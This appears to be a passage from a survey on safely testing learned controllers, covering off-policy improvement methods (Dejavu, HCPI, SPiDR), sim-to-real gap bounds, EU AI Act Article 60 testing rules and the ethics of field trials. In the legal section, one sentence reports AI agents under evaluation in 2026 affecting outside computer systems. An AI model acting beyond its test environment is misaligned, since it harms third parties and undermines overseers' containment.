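Dejavu builds on two 2015 papers by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* showed how to put a lower bound on a policy's expected reward without running it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, published later that year, turned this into an approval test. The method uses a fifth of the incumbent policy's records to find one promising candidate and the rest to test it. The split is necessary because a search through thousands of policies on the test data would probably find an unsafe one that passed by luck.

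Thomas and colleagues compared an exact bound with two common approximations. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill, the exact bound allowed a first improvement after 900 runs, or 400 with a more careful search for the candidate. The best approximation needed as few as 50. The method wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of cases, although the researchers had allowed 5%. It never did so on a problem based on a large company's advertising data.

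The older test's guarantee weakens over many updates. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* stated that the chance of accepting at least one unsafe policy in k rounds was at most 2δ, where δ is the chance allowed in each round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. At 5% per round, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer limits the risk. Dejavu's shrinking shares solve this problem. Its betting bound also lets engineers stop as soon as they have enough data, while the older test requires them to fix the amount in advance.

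Tangri and Calliess found that the older method stayed safe in their benchmarks but hardly improved its policy. The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to it, because they used the cautious exact bound and the method had to find each candidate from only 64 recorded runs, while Dejavu could train its candidates on millions of simulated steps. That is a real advantage of having a simulator, but it means the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the new test.

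*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes another approach, in which the new policy copies the existing one wherever there are too few records to judge an alternative. Like Dejavu's penalty, this keeps the policy close to what the plant has already done, but it applies only where data are scarce.

### Designing for the gap instead

Other researchers try to bound the difference between simulation and reality, then design a controller that can tolerate any difference within that bound. Such a controller can depart much further from the one already in use, and may not need an existing controller at all, but its safety depends on the bound being correct.

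*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses domain randomisation but adds a penalty where the simulated versions of the system differ in what happens next. The researchers tested the method on two real robots. According to their conference slides, the guarantee assumes a limit on how far the real system's behaviour can be from that of any simulated version.

In Tangri and Calliess's benchmarks, SPiDR stayed safe without training on any "real" data, but it earned less reward than Dejavu. They did use the "real" system for tuning, trying four or five values for the strength of SPiDR's penalty on each task. At a plant, those trials could have been dangerous. They suggest using the methods together, with SPiDR producing candidate controllers and Dejavu testing them.

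In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the gap between simulation and real hardware. They ran a robot from N randomly chosen states with random commands, compared its movement with a simple model's prediction, and recorded the largest error. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the error will not exceed that maximum in at least a fraction 1 − ε of similar situations. For 95% of situations at 95% confidence, N is 59, consistent with the 3/n rule. They then added disturbances of that size to the simulator and checked the controller there. Small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot carried out their navigation tasks without further tuning. But a bound that holds in 95% of situations could fail about five times in a run of 100 steps.

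A single number also has to be large enough for the worst situations, which makes the controller too cautious everywhere else. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) replaces it with a simulation-gap function, g, which can vary with the state x and the command u:

|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ g(x, u)

Here f is the next state according to a simple mathematical model, and f̂ is the next state of the system it represents. The researchers compare the two at a grid of points and fit a function g that is at least as large as every difference. They add an allowance for the spaces between the points, equal to the distance to the nearest grid point times the fastest rate at which the difference could change. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, use a neural network for g so that they don't have to guess its shape in advance. For a small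 wheeled robot, data collection and fitting took about a day and a half.

The early version ignored randomness. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran one of its controllers 1,000 times with realistic noise, and the simulated robot hit an obstacle in 44 of the runs. They then repeated each measurement 1,000 times to estimate the average gap and designed a new controller, which had no collisions in 1,000 runs. Their 95.95% guarantee applies to the robot's average path and does not limit the collision rate.

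The bound seems very loose. It allows a position error of about 11 centimetres per step, although the robot can travel only about 1 centimetre in that time. A more basic limitation is that f̂ was a detailed simulator in all these experiments. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on real systems to future work, so their results show only that a controller can transfer safely from a simple model to a better one.

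Real measurements would also be sparser, which makes the allowance for error between measured points harder to justify. Suppose engineers find a prediction error of 1°C at both 60°C and 80°C. If they know the error changes by at most 0.1°C per degree, it can be no more than 2°C at 70°C. Without such a limit, they couldn't bound the error at 70°C from these two measurements.

*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a plan enters conditions with no nearby data, no method can at once cover every system that fits the data, give a bound of finite width and leave the error unrestricted between the measurements. A limit on how fast the error changes has to come from outside the data, such as from the known physics of the process. Measurements can show that a proposed limit is wrong, but not that it holds where nobody has measured. This is a problem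 for the simulation-gap methods, which estimate the limit from their own data. In Huang and colleagues' method, the engineer supplies the limit, and a plan is not certified if the resulting bound is too wide to rule out a collision. In simulated tests, the method could certify some of these plans after receiving measurements from the relevant conditions.

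## European law and the ethics of testing on a live system

Dejavu checks a controller against a safety limit that the plant's owner has chosen. When the plant supplies a town's water, the people who drink it also have an interest in that limit and in whether the test should take place. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets conditions for some of these tests.

### Where the research exemption ends

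The EU AI Act exempts the research and testing that developers do before they sell an AI system or put it to use, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text, which defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment".

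Of the usual stages of testing, simulation and work with old logs are exempt, while advisory mode and direct control are not. Shadow mode is harder to classify because the controller receives live data from a working plant but is not yet doing its intended job.

The Act also exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, which probably include the plasma controllers on TCV. It excludes systems used only for military purposes too, so it would not cover a European equivalent of the X-62A.

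The limits of the research exemption became a practical issue in 2026, when software agents under evaluation at OpenAI and Anthropic affected other people's computer systems. The evaluations resembled laboratory work in that they were meant to stay in an isolated environment. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

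### When a utility's controller counts as high-risk

Losing the exemption has little effect unless the system is high-risk, because the detailed testing conditions apply only to high-risk systems. One high-risk category covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system that only optimises performance or automates a task no longer counts as one if its failure would not endanger health and safety.

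The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply these categories. According to a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the guidelines treat a utility's AI system as high-risk only if the government has designated the utility as a critical entity. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another.

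The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, lists software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, along with AI pressure sensors in water networks. Software that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. The page gives a similar reason for not classing a maintenance tool for gas pipelines as high-risk.

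By this reasoning, an independent interlock could take a learned controller out of the high-risk category. That seems reasonable if the interlock is independent and reliable. But the developer makes the first judgement, and a developer who overlooks a sensor shared by the controller and the interlock may wrongly conclude that the testing rules do not apply.

### A water company applies for a test

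Suppose a designated water company wants a learned controller to run the pumps and valves that maintain pressure for 40,000 people. Too much pressure can burst a main, and too little can let dirty water seep into the pipes. Failure could harm people's health, so the controller is probably high-risk. Article 60 sets the conditions for testing it outside a supervised sandbox.

| Condition | What it means for the water company |
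|---|---|
| Approved plan | The developer submits a testing plan to the national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. |
| Time limit | The test may last six months. The developer can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why. |
| Oversight | Qualified people at the developer and the water company must supervise the test and have the authority to act. |
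| Informed consent | The test's subjects must agree beforehand, and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. |
| Reversal | People must be able to reverse and disregard the controller's decisions. |
| Serious incidents | The developer must report them, and must suspend or end the test if it cannot reduce the danger at once. |
| Liability | The developer is liable for damage under ordinary liability law. |

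The authority can also inspect the test without warning. This is a useful power, since Uber's own checks on its operators were so rare.

The time limit prevents a company from calling a permanent installation a test, but it also limits what the company can learn from the test. By the 3/n rule, six months (about 4,380 hours) without a failure rules out only failure rates above about one in 1,460 hours, or one every two months. A full year without a failure lowers that threshold to one every four months. The programme at Yokkaichi took well over a year from the first advice to formal adoption, so it would not have fitted into the longest test Article 60 allows.

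The Act defines a subject as a person "who participates in testing in real-world conditions", and it is unclear whether this includes the 40,000 customers. If it does, the company needs their consent, because the only exception is for law enforcement. One refusal could then stop the test, since the company cannot keep a single house on the old controller when all the houses share the same pipes. If the customers are not subjects, the company does not need their consent, although they bear much of the risk. The authority will probably prefer not to treat them as subjects, because doing so would make almost any test on a shared network impossible.

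**Reversal.** The condition covers the controller's decisions and does not mention their effects. An operator can restart a pump that the controller has stopped, but cannot take back contaminated water that people have drunk. In practice, operators can reverse a decision effectively only if

time to notice + time to correct < time until harm

If a reservoir holds 2,000 cubic metres of usable water and the district uses 250 an hour, the operators have eight hours to restart the pumps. But a wrong valve movement may burst a main within seconds. A learned controller on an electricity grid needs an automatic backup because a sudden imbalance between supply and demand can also cause trouble within seconds.

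Article 60's reporting rule covers serious incidents, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A power cut that ends after an hour might not qualify, and neither would a near miss. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses many times without hitting a child, so a rule like this one would probably not have revealed the fault. The water company's plan should require staff to record every takeover by an operator or interlock, even though Article 60 does not require this.

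### Supervised sandboxes

Article 57 offers another route, the regulatory sandbox, in which a developer and an authority agree on a plan and the developer tests the system under the authority's supervision. The authority can suspend the test if the developer cannot adequately reduce a significant risk. A developer who follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act, but remains liable for harm to other people.

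A sandbox may appeal to the water company mainly because it is more flexible. The consent article applies to tests under Article 60, while in a sandbox the authority and the developer agree on suitable safeguards. They might choose public notices, a telephone line for complaints and extra protection for dialysis patients instead of collecting 40,000 signatures. This may not be allowed, however, because a sandbox plan must include the Article 60 testing plan "where applicable".

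At the end, the authority writes a report on what the developer did and learned. Other authorities must take this report positively into account when they assess the finished product. This rewards developers who accept supervision. But the authority that writes the report has also been advising the developer, so it may find it hard to admit that the test went badly.

### What changed in 2026

The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, and the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The omnibus postponed most of the obligations for high-risk systems, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

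| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world testing under Article 60 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| At least one sandbox available to every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in utilities and road traffic | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The testing rules already apply, but the article that determines which systems are high-risk does not apply to utilities until December 2027. It is therefore unclear how strictly Article 60 binds a water company before then.

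The delay could also encourage companies to cut tests short. McCann FitzGerald notes that high-risk systems already in use by 2 December 2027 stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A private utility could therefore avoid the high-risk obligations by putting its controller into full service early. A controller that learns every day also raises the practical question of whether retraining its policy counts as a significant change in design.

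The omnibus also extended Article 60's testing rules, which had covered only uses such as utilities and policing, to AI in several kinds of regulated product. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the wider rules began to apply.

A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of products that have their own safety laws, including cars, aircraft and now machinery. A state that does so must notify the Commission and adopt a framework that includes most of Article 60's conditions, including consent, but not the one about reversing decisions. That condition would be hard to meet on a road, because a car's decision to pull forward often cannot be reversed in time. Without that condition, limits on speed and area are more important.

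### Machinery law and functional-safety standards

Before the omnibus, a learned controller used as a safety component in a pump or factory robot could fall under both the AI Act and machinery law. The omnibus moved machinery to the group of products that the Act mostly leaves to their own laws. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

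The Machinery Regulation has rules for control systems whose behaviour evolves through learning. Such a system must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The first rule resembles the fixed ranges used in the cooling trials.

Functional-safety standards describe how to show that a protective function will work when needed. The main one, IEC 61508, advises against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels. In 2024, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, AI that only influences one (for instance, by making a safety system act more often), and AI that engineers have separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function.

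A learned controller with an interlock usually only influences the safety function. But if a new version of the controller runs into danger ten times as often, the combined failure rate of controller and interlock rises tenfold, even if the interlock is unchanged. Engineers therefore have to count how often each new version triggers the interlock. The technical report is only guidance, so following it does not prove that a system complies with the AI Act.

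### Treating a new technology as an experiment

A lawful test can still be unfair to the people it puts at risk. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of it to assess its risks and benefits reliably. Since nobody can predict all the effects, he argues, society should introduce such a technology gradually and learn from each step. He proposes 16 conditions for doing this responsibly, based on four principles of medical ethics:

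- **avoiding harm:** nobody can reasonably learn the same things another way, and the experimenters contain the risks, monitor them, expand gradually and are willing to stop
- **doing good:** the experiment can reasonably be expected to benefit society, and everyone knows who is responsible for what
- **respecting autonomy:** the people affected receive information, can influence the experiment and can withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body has approved it
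- **justice:** vulnerable people have extra protection, the benefits and dangers fall fairly, and the experimenters reverse any harm or compensate for it

The conditions about avoiding harm closely match good engineering practice, which is to test in simulation first, use a backup controller to limit the risk, and expand gradually, as Zhan and colleagues did in their server rooms.

The framework adds most when deciding who should carry the remaining risk. At Yokkaichi, the company that hoped to save steam would also have paid for spoiled batches, which gave it a good reason to be careful. Workers and neighbours shared the risk of an accident but did not directly share the savings. A driverless-car company hopes to gain a market, while some of the risk falls on pedestrians who may never use its service.

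### Where clinical trials are a poor model

Clinical trials, like field tests of learned controllers, expose people to something before anyone knows whether it is safe. Researchers start with small groups, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and an independent board can stop the trial. These safeguards would also suit learned controllers.

Individual consent is harder to apply to tests on live systems. A patient who refuses a new drug can normally have the usual treatment, but a household cannot refuse the water pressure that its neighbours receive. A pedestrian could avoid a test car only by staying off the street. Even people who can refuse may not consent freely. A control-room operator, for example, may agree to a test for fear of seeming difficult. The AI Act lets member states and collective agreements give workers stronger protection, and an agreement with a union may reflect workers'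 wishes better than individual consent forms.

Most of the danger in a drug trial falls on the patients, who may benefit from the drug, while a test car can endanger pedestrians who gain nothing from the encounter. A drug also normally stays the same throughout a trial, but engineers may retrain a controller overnight and expose people to a different policy from the one they agreed to.

Van de Poel's framework partly addresses the problem by combining information, influence and public approval instead of relying on individual signatures alone. This is the best available answer for a shared network or street, but it is not the same as consent. A city council can approve a test that puts most of the risk on one neighbourhood, and residents elsewhere may vote for it. The fair distribution condition must therefore limit what public approval can justify.

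### Deciding beforehand when to stop

Researchers running a clinical trial often write down in advance which results would make them stop, because people who have spent years on a treatment are bad at judging unfavorable results. Engineers testing a live system can also write down in advance which events would make them stop, and can include events much milder than an injury.

Suppose the water company's developer says that operators will have to take over from the controller no more than once in 1,000 hours. A six-month test should then have at most about 4.4 takeovers on average, and the plan might be to stop at the tenth. If takeovers occur independently and the developer is right, the test has at most about a 1.4% chance of stopping needlessly. If the true rate is three times as high, the test has an 84% chance of stopping before the six months are over.

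Counting takeovers works only if operators feel free to take over. At Yokkaichi, some telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, and the team let it continue. A rule that ends the whole test at the tenth takeover could make a manager even more reluctant to approve one. Operators therefore need to be able to take over without permission, and someone outside the project should do the counting. A single event should stop the test at once if it shows that the controller has learned something basic about the process wrongly, such as opening a valve to lower a level when opening it raises the level.

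### The cost of waiting

Caution can also harm people, though the victims are harder to identify. If a controller would save lives or energy, some lives are lost or some energy is wasted during each month of further testing. If field tests were banned, the first customers would become the test subjects, probably with less monitoring and no plan for stopping.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the case for self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) by comparing two policies: allowing sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver, or waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They used a computer model to test many assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. The earlier start saved more lives in nearly all of the short-term scenarios and in all of the long-term ones, in some by more than half a million.

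The conclusion is strong if the cars really are 10% safer, but a field test is supposed to find that out. Suppose that a car is 10% safer than a human driver with probability p, and otherwise twice as dangerous. Replacing human drivers with it reduces expected harm only if

p × 10% > (1 − p) × 100%

so p must be above 91%. Kalra's own earlier work with Paddock showed that a company would need billions of miles to demonstrate a modest improvement in the death rate. The argument in *The Enemy of Good* therefore justifies releasing a car that other evidence has shown to be safer, and gives much less support to releasing one whose safety nobody knows.

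The engineer Philip Koopman gives another reply in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), arguing that a lower overall death rate is not enough if the new cars shift risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians. A fleet that saved 20 drivers and killed 10 more pedestrians would reduce total deaths, but the pedestrians' families could reasonably object.

Careless testing can itself cause delay, as Uber and Cruise found when crashes halted their programmes.

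### A cooling plant and a public road

The two positions look very different when applied to a cooling plant in an office building and to driverless cars.

| Van de Poel's condition | Cooling plant | Public road |
|---|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn | Often met, because many buildings have no accurate simulator | Met only after simulation and track tests have found what they can |
| Containing the risk | Fixed limits, and the old controller can take over | Low speeds and a small area help, but no single action is always safe |
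| Information and withdrawal | Occupants can read a notice and report discomfort | Passengers can decline, but pedestrians cannot |
| Fair distribution | The owner saves money and occupants may be too warm | The company gains first and people outside the car share the risk |
| Reversing harm | The building cools down again within hours | Nobody can reverse a death or a permanent injury |

For the cooling plant, the argument against delay is fairly clearly the stronger one. The learned controllers in the earlier trials saved energy, and the worst likely outcome in an office is a warm building. Even saving about 5 kilowatts, as in one of Zhan and colleagues' server rooms, adds up to 44 megawatt-hours over a year. Demanding years of proof before such a trial would waste energy and protect almost nobody. The exceptions are places where heat is dangerous. One of Luo and colleagues' sites included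 a clinic, and a data centre may run a hospital's records or an emergency telephone service. Such sites need tighter limits or should keep the old controller until the new one has worked well elsewhere.

There are good reasons for both positions when the test is on a public road. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars have avoided about 55 crashes causing serious injury or death. A rule that kept every driverless car off the road until its maker had proved it safe would have prevented that benefit. But while Uber was testing its car in Tempe, nobody could have known from a general argument about progress whether it would prove as safe as Waymo's.

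A small first stage limits the harm if optimistic predictions about safety are wrong. A car twice as dangerous as the human drivers in Waymo's cities would cause about four extra injury crashes in its first million miles, which might be enough to reveal the problem, and about 380 over 100 million miles. Road tests are therefore easiest to defend when the company begins with a small fleet at low speed, expands only after an outside body has seen the records, and pays for any harm without making the victim prove fault. The people hit in the first million miles will still not have agreed to the test, which is a strong reason to finish simulations and track tests before road testing begins.
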